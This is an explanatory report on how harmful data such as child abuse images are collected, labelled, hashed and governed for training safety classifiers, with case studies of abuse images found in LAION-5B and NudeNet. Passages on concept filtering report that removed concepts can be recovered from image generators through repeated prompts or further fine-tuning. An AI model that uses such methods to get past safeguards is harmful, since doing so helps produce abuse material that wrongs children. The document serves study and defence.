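# Governing the harmful data used to train AI safety systems

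## Why safety systems need harmful data, and what can go wrong with it

Companies that run chatbots, image generators and social platforms rely on automated systems to stop harmful material. Filters remove bad items from a dataset before a model trains on it. Safety classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful inputs or outputs, let a company block, remove or report what they flag. Developers also train chat models to refuse certain requests. Building or testing any of these safeguards requires examples of harmful material, such as abuse images, threats, extremist text and instructions for making weapons. A harmful corpus is a collection of such material held to train or test a safety system.

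A collection of harmful data can harm the people who view it, wrong the people who appear in it, expose its holder to prosecution and help attackers if it leaks. Governing it means deciding who may collect it, who has to view it, how long to keep it and who else may have a copy.

### How a classifier learns from examples

Suppose a company wants to catch threats of violence in messages to its chatbot. Staff first define what counts as a threat, with rules for difficult cases such as a threat made by a character in a novel. Paid data labellers then read thousands of messages and mark each one as a threat or not. During training, the model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and an algorithm compares that score with the human label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the next score closer to the label. After many rounds, the model can score messages that were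 not in the training set. The company picks a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and blocks any message that scores above it.

Engineers judge a detector mainly by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful; the rest are false positives, harmless items flagged by mistake. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item usually raises recall and lowers precision.

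Harmful messages are rare, which makes it hard to build a detector for them. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. A random sample of 100,000 prompts would therefore hold about 17 such threats. A threat detector that flagged nothing would be right more than 99.9% of the time, and training that rewards average accuracy pushes a model in that direction. Because threats are so rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. A detector that caught all 17 threats but wrongly flagged 1% of the other prompts would produce about 1,000 false positives, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

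A model trained on only a handful of harmful examples can also learn to recognize them by an incidental feature they share, such as a word or a sentence pattern. It then misses harmful messages that lack the feature and blocks harmless ones that have it. An early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Kim and Kim (2026) note in *Refuse without Refusal* that models often confuse questions like "How do I shoot someone?", which they should refuse, with ones like "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which they should answer. Kim and Kim traced part of the problem to stock refusal sentences in the training data, which encourage a model to react to surface cues. Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals and kept safety about the same.

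More harmful examples help safety classifiers a good deal. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven language models answer about 6,000 prompts and labelled the 41,944 resulting exchanges. Only 3.66% were harmful, and ordinary training worked badly on such an unbalanced set. The team tried repeating the harmful examples or counting mistakes on them more heavily. With the heavier counting, an existing classifier, Llama Guard 3 8B, went from catching 45% of harmful exchanges to 88%, and its precision rose from 17% to 75%. The training set held roughly 1,100 harmful exchanges. Part of the gain came from the classifier learning the team's definition of harm, which also required examples.

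The variety of the data matters as well as the quantity. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that looks up similar past cases in a library instead of training on them. Its recall on the worst-performing category fell from 76.6% to 51.4% when the largest category in the library had eight times as many cases as the smallest. Filling half the library with near-duplicates lowered the system's overall score, which combines precision and recall, from 83.8 to 76.3.

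Some recent work, however, suggests that developers may need less harmful data, though they still need some. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. With only one to ten examples of the target, adding many ordinary examples improved the best probes on an email spam test and on MASK, a test of model honesty. Recall fell slightly on text-message spam, which was absent from training. Spam is plentiful and repetitive, which makes it an easy test, so the result does not establish how few examples would be enough for abuse or weapons. An even split between safe and unsafe examples is also not always best. *TWGuard* (2026), which studies a safety filter for Taiwanese users, compared a balanced training set with one that kept the natural mix, in which about 7% of examples were unsafe.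 The natural mix produced fewer false positives but missed slightly more unsafe content.

### Where harmful data comes from

Some harmful data is collected deliberately. The classifier in *SafeThinker* (2026) was trained on 6,000 harmless examples from two public collections and 4,950 harmful requests from a third. OpenAI used its own users' prompts, with personal details masked. It labelled a random sample of them, plus those that the current model scored as probably harmful or near 0.5, where it was least certain. This method, called active learning, found up to 22 times more harmful examples than random sampling. For abuse images, public bodies collect the data. The data for *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) came from experts at NASK-Dyżurnet, a Polish public agency whose staff handle illegal material daily.

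Developers of large models also acquire harmful data by accident, because they collect billions of texts and images from the web with little cleaning. Investigators have found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in datasets used to train popular models, and the best-known case is LAION-5B. CSAM means images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, including AI-made images where the law covers them. Developers therefore have to check whether their datasets contain harmful material they never wanted. OpenAI states that it detects and removes CSAM from its training data and reports confirmed cases.

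Models can also write the examples. This synthetic data suits categories too rare to collect. Markov and colleagues filled templates with random details (a narrator, a setting, a writing level) and had GPT-3 produce posts about self-harm to get their classifier started. To fix the "black women." error, they added 69,000 curated sentences pairing the same insults with groups of people and with objects, such as a black blanket. A standard measure of accuracy on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. Performance got worse when they mixed in uncurated synthetic text amounting to twice their existing training set. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write 200 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject with the same key nouns.

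### Illegal material and lawful but dangerous material

Developers can use synthetic self-harm posts because writing them is legal, but they generally cannot use synthetic CSAM because creating it is generally illegal. Most of the law on harmful data depends on this distinction, and a developer's good intentions usually do not make it legal to create prohibited material.

CSAM is illegal to possess in most countries, whatever the motive. The tenth edition of the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children's review of national laws found only 10 countries without any law specifically on CSAM (ICMEC, 2023). Another 48 had partial laws, and 28 of those countries did not make simple possession a crime. The Internet Watch Foundation, however, describes images that meet the Interpol Baseline, an international standard for the clearest cases, as illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries.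 That seems to conflict with ICMEC's count, unless general obscenity laws or bans on distribution cover these images where CSAM laws do not.

It is usually legal for a company to hold threats, racist abuse, descriptions of violence, malicious software and much weapons-related science, to pay people to label them, to generate more and to publish the result. Privacy law still applies, though, and some countries restrict certain terrorist material. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, notes that examples of AI-written malware are legal to develop and train on, and that leading laboratories actively build such datasets. Legal material can still do harm. Labellers can suffer from reading it, and a leaked file of dangerous instructions threatens people who have no connection with the developer.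 Where no possession law restricts such material, the developer's own policies have to.

### Finding known images by their fingerprints

A platform can use hash matching to recognise an image already identified as illegal, without holding a copy of it or training a model. Software computes a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known illegal files.

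A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one pixel of an image likewise yields an entirely new hash, as the Internet Watch Foundation explains in *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. This makes false matches extremely unlikely, but it also means that a resized picture will no longer match the original's hash on a list of known images.

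A perceptual hash stays similar when the picture changes a little. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives a simplified example in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). Software turns a photograph grey, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. The result is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. If somebody then darkens one corner and the last digit flips to 0, the other 24 digits still agree, and a system that tolerates, say, two differences would report a match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, developed with Dartmouth College in 2009, uses a related but far more elaborate method.

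Because of this tolerance, two unrelated pictures can share a hash. Sexton (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation's technology chief, writes in *Separating fact from fiction* that when a fingerprint is in the database, "we know the content is an image of a child being sexually abused." That is true of cryptographic matches if the list is accurate, but for perceptual matches it is safer to assume, as Ofcom does, a "non-negligible" risk of error.

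Three organisations do much of the work behind these lists:

- The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives American companies' reports of suspected CSAM through its CyberTipline and passes them to police. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports that year and was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of it.
- The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed. IWF's *All-time hash data* gives its list as 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, all from images and videos that human assessors had graded.
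- The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) is a charity that runs Canada's national tipline and Project Arachnid, a system that searches the web for known abuse images and sends removal notices to the companies hosting them.

Hash matching can detect only images that someone has already found and hashed. Even a second picture of the same scene from another angle will usually produce a different hash. A classifier can flag new images because it has learned patterns common to many images, but it makes more mistakes, so people have to check its output. Unlike hash matching, it also requires access to a large number of the images themselves during training.

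### One photograph, from collection to deletion

Every further copy of a photograph of a child's abuse wrongs the person in it again. NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. If somebody uploads such a photograph to a file-sharing service, and the service detects and reports it, the photograph is collected through a legal route. But a researcher whose web crawler picks up the same photograph may be in legal trouble before opening the file. *Semi-Supervised Classification of Social Media Posts* (2021), a project on sex trafficking, warns other researchers that they could be liable for downloading such an image, or even for storing its web address, and advises them to report the image to NCMEC and remove it.

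Next, a person has to view and label the data, which can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. Checking the labels for accuracy adds to the viewing. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before its hash joins the list shared with companies, and the IWF has a second team check the first team's grading. The checks are needed because experts often disagree about an older teenager's age or about what counts as indecent, and a wrong entry can mark an innocent picture as criminal. In text moderation, OpenAI's team also had suspect labels audited, and if more than 30% of the audited sample was wrong, labellers reviewed all the suspect items again.

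Whoever holds a harmful photograph must either store it or destroy it and keep only its hash. A stored copy can leak and put the image back into circulation, and a leak of weapons instructions could endanger the public. Keeping only the hash is safer, but Ofcom points out that without the originals it may be impossible to tell why an entry is on the list, or to rebuild the list with a better hash function. Researchers have also produced rough likenesses of original pictures from perceptual hashes, so a leaked list could expose the people in them.

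Researchers who train detectors usually have no access to the sensitive photographs. In *Seeing without Looking*, Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022) studied a set of just over 2,000 images, some of them ordinary pictures, produced with Brazil's federal police. Only police experts had direct access to the sensitive ones. This protects the researchers legally and psychologically, but it means they must design a detector for pictures they will never see and judge its errors at second hand. The Polish team could show readers only its false positives on neutral images and adult pornography.

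Sharing the data raises the same problem as storing it, but with more people involved. Laranjeira and colleagues published only statistics about the whole set. They withheld the detailed numerical descriptions that a neural network computes for each image, because someone might use them with a generative model to make new abuse material. Classifiers trained on police data usually stay private for similar reasons, so outsiders cannot compare them or look for their blind spots.

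Deleting a photograph does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Kale and colleagues describe retraining from scratch without the harmful data as the gold standard for removing that influence, but this can be prohibitively expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods try to erase a concept from a finished model, but they offer only probabilistic assurance, and carefully written prompts can bring the concept back.

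### The central conflict

At almost every step, the safest thing to do with the photograph is to have less to do with it. A classifier needs the opposite: many images, careful labels, outside testing and copies that last long enough to correct mistakes. The data that makes the system work is data that most rules say nobody should hold. Kale and colleagues set out who may do what with CSAM, mainly from a United States perspective:

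| | Access CSAM | Use hash lists | Train on CSAM | Generate CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | No, with narrow exceptions | No |
| Reporting hotlines, such as NCMEC and the IWF | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The companies that build image generators therefore mostly cannot use the training data or run the most direct test of their safeguards, which is to try to make a model produce CSAM. Hotlines hold the data but are not allowed to run that test. Police are allowed to do everything in the table but often lack the money or the technical staff. There is no public benchmark for comparing detectors.

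Kale and colleagues argue that more consistent use of ordinary methods, such as cleaning the data, filtering outputs and testing the model, is not enough for child safety because these methods assume access to the harmful data. Their argument is persuasive for CSAM but much weaker for extremist text or malware, which developers can lawfully collect and test against.

Engineers can partly avoid training on real abuse images by training one model to estimate age and another to recognise adult pornography, both on legal images, and combining the two. Laranjeira and colleagues observe that such a system still needs real abuse images to show that it works in practice. Yet they also hold that only law enforcement has, and should have, those images.

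## Abuse images in LAION-5B, a web-scale image dataset

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 so that researchers outside the largest companies could train image models. In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies harm done through technology, showed that some of the links led to CSAM. By then developers had trained popular image generators on parts of the list.

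### How LAION built the dataset

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded LAION in 2021, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). At the time, companies such as OpenAI were training models on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures without releasing the collections. In *LAION-5B* (2022), Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues set out to make an open equivalent. They started from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages, and extracted the address of each image that came with alt text, a short description for people who cannot see the picture. They downloaded the images using about 300 small cloud computers. They then rated each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and dropped those with low scores, about 90% of the original 50 billion.

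According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the team discarded the pictures after computing the scores. It published a table in which each row gives an image's address, caption, dimensions and CLIP score, along with an automatic estimate of how likely the image is to be "unsafe", which mainly means sexual. Anyone who wants to train a model on LAION-5B has to run a program that downloads the pictures again from those addresses, and so ends up holding copies of them.

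Schuhmann and colleagues filtered for illegal content by using CLIP to look for images that matched a set of unwanted descriptions. They kept material that was merely offensive but tagged it so that users could decide for themselves. They tagged about 3% of images as unsafe. They recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against building products on it without careful checks.

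Their paper also lists Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, among the dataset's successes. Its developers trained it on the English-language pairs and on two smaller selections, one of high-resolution pictures and one of pictures that a model had rated as attractive. Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, helped fund LAION. Its partner Runway released version 1.5, which was at the centre of the later dispute. Google used LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, to train its first Imagen model. A Google spokesperson told the reporters of 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) that Google never released that model and that Imagen never used LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) lists both Imagen and Midjourney among the generators trained on subsets of LAION-5B. The disagreement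 may be only about names, since Schuhmann and colleagues describe LAION-400M as a subset of LAION-5B.

### Earlier audits of image datasets

Researchers had been finding unwanted material in image datasets for several years. 80 Million Tiny Images dates from 2006. Its creators, at MIT and New York University, ran automated image searches for more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, and saved the results under each noun. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, showed that the nouns included racial slurs. VentureBeat reported that nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the N-word. The creators apologised, withdrew the dataset permanently and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a statement that The Next Web (2020) reprinted, they said they did not try to clean the dataset by hand because people often cannot tell what a picture of 32 by 32 pixels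 shows.

LAION-400M, a dataset of about 414 million image-text pairs, was released in 2021 with a public search page. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found that searches for ordinary words for women, relatives and nationalities returned pornography, including depictions of rape. Because the search tool might have caused these results, they also checked the captions directly. Of 16,766 captions containing "nun", they counted 2,761 with a sexual term in the caption or the web address, and LAION's own filter had marked only 273 of those as unsafe. The count is rough, since their list of terms included "hot", which also occurs inside "photo". If the search matched parts of words, it would have caught many innocent entries, though this would not affect the search page results.

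In a follow-up, *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran an automatic hate-speech detector over 16 million captions from LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B. It flagged about 0.6% of the captions from the smaller dataset as hateful and about 0.7% of those from the larger. They attribute the rise to scale, but LAION had also loosened its CLIP threshold between the two releases, so scale may not be the whole explanation. Some hateful captions remained even after strict filtering by the unsafe score, because that score is based only on the image. Neither audit of LAION's data measured CSAM, but both gave reason to distrust the scores that LAION expected its users to rely on.

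### The Stanford study, step by step

LAION's staff knew they might have missed some illegal images. 404 Media reported that when a researcher asked about such images on LAION's public chat server in 2021, the lead engineer, Richard Vencu, answered that the team had tried to remove them but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 somebody flagged a disturbing caption to Hugging Face, the platform that hosted the dataset, and a LAION-5B engineer replied seven months later. The AI researcher Alex Champandard later found a similar caption and alerted Thiel.

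American law bars ordinary research groups from searching for or viewing abuse images. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, therefore used several automated methods and outside reviewers who could lawfully view the results. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about the work in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

Checking all of LAION-5B with Microsoft's PhotoDNA service would have taken some 37 years at the default limit of about five queries a second, so Thiel started with the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. The study covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), or about half of one percent of the dataset. The classifier's score only suggests which pictures to check, and pictures with low scores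 could still show abuse. Because Thiel chose entries that already looked suspicious, the share of abuse images among them can't be used to estimate the share in the whole dataset.

He then submitted the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched each picture and compared its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images, so Stanford did not have to download the files. A match is strong evidence that the picture is a known abuse image or a close copy of one. Failure to match shows very little, since the picture may be new, missing from the hash lists or no longer online. About 30% of the links that the team checked were already dead.

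Thiel passed the matches to C3P, whose analysts could open them. The analysts confirmed which of the suspected images showed abuse, and separated these from false positives and from pictures in which they could not judge the person's age. Removing the false positives also helped the next step, because a search that started from them would have looked for irrelevant pictures.

That step was a nearest-neighbour search. CLIP turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and pictures of similar subjects get similar numbers. Software compared the numbers for confirmed images with those for other entries in the dataset and produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates. A near neighbour has a similar subject but may well be lawful adult pornography, so Thiel ran the candidates through PhotoDNA too.

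To look for abuse images missing from the hash lists, the team ran unmatched pictures through a classifier from Thorn. The classifier ran in a temporary cloud environment, so the team's software did process some pictures, though no researcher looked at them. The classifier's score is only a probability, so Thiel again sent the highest-scoring links to C3P for a decision.

The team also compared cryptographic hashes supplied by NCMEC with those LAION had already computed for its images. This comparison didn't require the images themselves, so it worked for dead links as well as live ones. A match shows that the identical file was at that address when LAION computed the hash. The method could not detect resized or edited copies.

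### How many images there were

Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside reviewers confirmed 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 are unconfirmed but not necessarily false positives. For example, C3P could not open dead links and sometimes could not tell a person's age. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, gives Stanford's count as 1,679 without explaining the difference. The counts may differ because Stanford revised the report several times in the days after it appeared.

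The confirmed images amount to about one entry in 5.8 million. Thiel called his result a significant undercount because the hash lists are incomplete, many pictures had gone offline, he had no access to the images LAION originally downloaded, and the classifier for unsafe content that guided his search makes mistakes. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's review of Project Arachnid independently supports his point about hash lists. The centre reported that its staff had not yet assessed more than 32.8 million suspect images and videos.

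Thiel told Hendrix that dead links alone probably made the true figure 30 to 50% higher than what he had found. His "gut feeling" was that the true figure was two to five times what he had found. The lower estimate combines a measured share of dead links with a reasonable guess that abuse images disappear faster than others. Thiel knew the data well, but no calculation supports his higher estimate.

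The study establishes that a person who downloaded all of LAION-5B without special precautions would have held illegal images. It could not determine the total number of these images, and it did not trace which of them had reached a particular model.

### Whether the images taught models to produce CSAM

Fortune (2023) reported that, until Thiel's study, anti-abuse researchers thought image generators produced abuse images by combining what they had learned separately from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. The discovery of real abuse images in the training data suggested a more direct cause. The Stanford Internet Observatory's public summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, states that models "are trained directly on CSAM". Thiel was more careful in his report, writing that the images probably had some influence on a model's output,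 but not necessarily a drastic one beyond the model's ability to combine concepts.

Stable Diffusion likely trained on some of the abuse images, but the evidence is indirect. Stability AI said that its models had used a filtered subset of LAION-5B, and it declined to tell The Register whether that subset contained CSAM. LAION later found 788 matches between Thiel's list of hashes and the English part of the dataset, which Schuhmann and colleagues name as training data for Stable Diffusion. The number of abuse images used in training is unknown, because links may have died or filters may have removed entries before training began.

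To measure the effect of the abuse images directly, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the images and one without, and compare what they can produce. They would have to possess CSAM to train the first, and testing either model might create more. The available evidence is indirect and mixed. A thousand or even several thousand images among billions are unlikely to explain a broad ability to produce such material. But models reproduce pictures more readily when those pictures appear many times in the training data, and LAION-5B contains an estimated 700 million duplicates. Thiel was particularly worried that repeated copies of the same abuse image could lead a model to produce likenesses of a specific victim.

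Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the other explanation with a lawful stand-in. They removed pictures of children from training datasets, trained image generators from scratch on the rest, and checked whether the models could still generate a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children found 94% of these pictures, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. Users could still get the filtered models to generate the child with high probability in at most 12 prompts, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Someone with a copy of a model's weights could undo the protection by training it further on ordinary photographs of children, even when the filtering had been perfect.

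A child wearing glasses is a much simpler combination than a child in a sexual image, and the training sets were far smaller than LAION-5B, so the experiment's figures cannot be applied directly to models trained on LAION-5B. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that deleting a few thousand abuse images would remove a generator's ability to produce new ones if it was also trained on millions of images of children and a great deal of pornography. Thiel told Hendrix that Stable Diffusion's early developers had included all three kinds of image. Thorn gives the same explanation in a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), citing both the CSAM in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data and the mixture of sexual images of adults with harmless images of children.

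Thorn and other child-safety groups accordingly recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Developers can remove either the children or the sexual content, but both options have drawbacks. Creţu and colleagues found that models trained without pictures of children had trouble drawing playgrounds, and tended not to draw young women when asked for a "mother". For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI tried to remove the sexual content by filtering out pictures with high unsafe scores. Many users disliked the result and stayed with version 1.5, and researchers later showed that the filtered models could still produce explicit images.

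Whatever the answer, the wrong that each copy does to the child in it is reason enough to remove abuse images from training data.

### Withdrawal and cleaning

LAION (2023) took its datasets offline on 19 December, the day before Stanford published its findings. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it told users that European privacy law required them to delete the abuse images immediately. LAION expected to be back online in the second half of January, but this took until 30 August 2024.

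When LAION (2024) published the cleaned version, it complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before their release, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first so that it can fix the problem before anyone exploits it. Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION beforehand, so the complaint seems fair on this point. It is weaker, however, because the warning on Hugging Face went unanswered for seven months.

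Deleting only the illegal entries from LAION's public list of links would have exposed them. Old copies were already in circulation, so anyone could have compared the old and new versions and used the difference as a directory of abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that he had begun the project hoping to remove just the bad links, but had given up on the idea for this reason. LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so that comparing the versions doesn't reveal which were illegal.

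To find the illegal entries, LAION compared hashes from its partners with fingerprints it had computed for its images in early 2023, so its staff never had to open a link.

| Supplier of hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total after removing overlaps | | 2,236 |

The result, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion pairs and comes in two versions. For the "research" version, LAION removed 65 million entries that combined a very high unsafe score with suspicious words in the caption. For the "research-safe" version, it removed 176 million, including most of the pornography. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. Users must give their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading either version.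 *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a new training set built from Re-LAION-5B.

LAION describes 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" on links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and argues that this figure refutes claims of many thousands of such links. The figure cannot refute those claims, because it covers only images that C3P, the IWF or Thiel had already listed, and it relies on exact matching, which misses altered copies. About 1,400 of Thiel's own hashes matched nothing, and LAION does not explain why. LAION is right that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by 2024, which reduces the danger that someone could still follow them. But a developer who downloaded the images in 2022 may have trained on some whose links died afterwards.

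Cleaning the list does not change the copies of LAION-5B that people had already downloaded. LAION has urged their owners to switch to the new version or use it to clean their own copies, but cannot make them do so. Nor does cleaning change models that developers have already trained, where Thiel thought most of the harm lay. He estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and recommended that platforms stop distributing them unless their makers had added safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway eventually removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, which makes the original harder to find but does not remove existing copies. Re-LAION-5B may also still contain abuse images that no organisation has yet identified and that the broader filters did not catch.

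Thiel argued that if LAION had worked with a child-safety organisation while assembling the dataset, it could have removed all the known abuse images. LAION now concedes that filters alone are not reliable enough and recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

### Open datasets, closed datasets and who can check them

LAION argues that openness is the safer policy because anyone can inspect an open dataset and help to correct it. The history partly supports this. Birhane and her co-authors could audit LAION's captions, and Thiel could scan its links, because LAION had published them. No outsider could have done the same for the private collections behind OpenAI's or Google's early image models. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspected other generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and he did not want readers to treat his findings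 as a case against open-source work.

The objection is that an audit after release comes too late. By the time Thiel published, Stable Diffusion had been public for more than a year, and anyone who downloaded the dataset could get the links to abuse images. Thiel thought that a scrape of the entire web, if made at all, should have stayed within a research project until someone had examined it much more rigorously. A company can add filters after discovering a problem if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not once strangers have the weights. Academic review did not slow the release either. Gupta reports that ethics reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had serious concerns about the LAION-5B paper but recommended accepting it because they thought the dataset's makers would share it anyway. The conference then gave the paper an award.

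Both sides have a point, but about different stages. Publishing the dataset openly made it possible to discover the abuse images, but it also spread them before anyone had checked for them. A developer can avoid spreading such images by matching a dataset against hash lists before publishing it, which takes far less effort than withdrawing it later.

Few published scans of other web-scale datasets are available for comparison. DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, also consists of links from Common Crawl and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, so it may well contain some of the same links to abuse images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* audited CommonPool for personal information but did not repeat Thiel's search. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), which introduces another large set of captioned web images, describes relying on the filters of its source datasets and on a commercial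 captioning service that blocks child-safety violations. Those measures may remove a good deal of abuse material, but they don't show how much was there or how much remains. Gupta considers it almost certain that datasets larger than LAION-5B contain CSAM. Abuse images were also later found in a smaller dataset, NudeNet, which was built to detect nudity.

Developers have become more cautious about revealing their training data, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, and it is now hard to tell how much current image generators depend on LAION's data. LAION's experience gives them another reason for caution, since publishing a dataset exposes a company to scrutiny that secretive competitors avoid. Thiel proposed opening closed training sets to public audit as well. Without such audits, a company can still check its own data against hash lists, as Amazon has done, but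 outsiders cannot verify the results.

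## Abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset built to detect nudity

In October 2025 C3P announced that NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images with software for detecting nudity, contained images of child sexual abuse. Such images had already reached the training data of image generators through LAION-5B, but NudeNet was made for a safety tool and had seemed to offer developers lawful material for training nudity detectors.

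### The dataset and the software

NudeNet was largely one developer's project. In a launch note on *Do you use NudeNet?*, a page on the product-announcement site Product Hunt, its creator described spending two months "collecting and curating" the data. The pictures came from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Looking at 700,000 pictures for one second each would take 194 hours, and a second is rarely enough to judge whether someone is 17 or 19. Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, began offering the collection for download in June 2019.

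The software includes a classifier, which scores a whole picture, and a detector, which draws a box around each body part it finds, with a label and a confidence score. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of fast image generators, counts a picture as unsafe if the detector finds any of five kinds of exposed body part with a confidence of at least 0.2. The developer, notAI.tech, describes the software on its *NudeNet* page as the best open-source option for nudity detection. People can install a finished model without downloading the photographs used to train it, so many users of NudeNet never held the dataset.

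### The developer who lost his Google account

Mark Russo, an independent developer, was building an app that detects nudity on the user's own device. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, he unzipped the NudeNet dataset into his Google Drive to test the app. Google's automated systems detected abuse images, and on 31 July 2025 he lost the Gmail account he had held for 14 years, as well as the services that ran his apps and earned him advertising money.

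Russo appealed the same day, explaining that the pictures came from what he believed was a reputable research dataset of adults. Google upheld the suspension and rejected a second appeal. Russo also contacted NCMEC and C3P, and his tip led C3P to examine the dataset. Google restored his account months after the suspension, and only after a reporter asked about it. A spokesperson told 404 Media that reviewers "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious."

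Google suspended Russo for the upload before he had reported anything, which its stated practice allows. Jasper (2022) writes in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that the company removes such material, reports it and often suspends the account, while trying to minimise wrongful suspensions. The automated detection worked, but the human review failed even though Russo had told Google where the files came from. Other researchers who hear of his case may well delete a suspicious dataset quietly instead of reporting it.

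### What C3P found

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection used image-matching software and reviewed pictures by hand, according to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. It found nearly 680 images in the dataset that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors.

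The total of 680 includes both verified and suspected images, and some of the "other harmful" images may not be criminal. The total could also be too low, because C3P looked only for material it already knew about. *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (Taylor, 2025), a National Post report, refers at one point to more than 120 victims, but C3P counted images, and several may show the same child.

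About one in 1,000 NudeNet pictures was on C3P's list. Thiel's study of LAION-5B found roughly one suspected image per 10,000 entries, even though he started with the entries most likely to be unsafe. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods and many of LAION's links were dead. Still, a higher rate in NudeNet is unsurprising, since its creator deliberately collected sexual pictures, some from sites where strangers upload them.

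C3P also found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used the dataset or used a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. At least one of the groups that used the dataset was based in Canada. C3P did not present the 50 works as a random sample, so they are not a safe basis for estimating how many research groups held the files.

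### A university that downloaded the files in good faith

NudeNet downloads contained the image files, whereas LAION published links. Maiberg (2025), in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, writes that people who downloaded NudeNet could not have known about the abuse images without looking for them, but that having the files would be "technically criminal." *Incident 1349*, the entry for the case in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists academic researchers both among those who deployed the system and among those it harmed.

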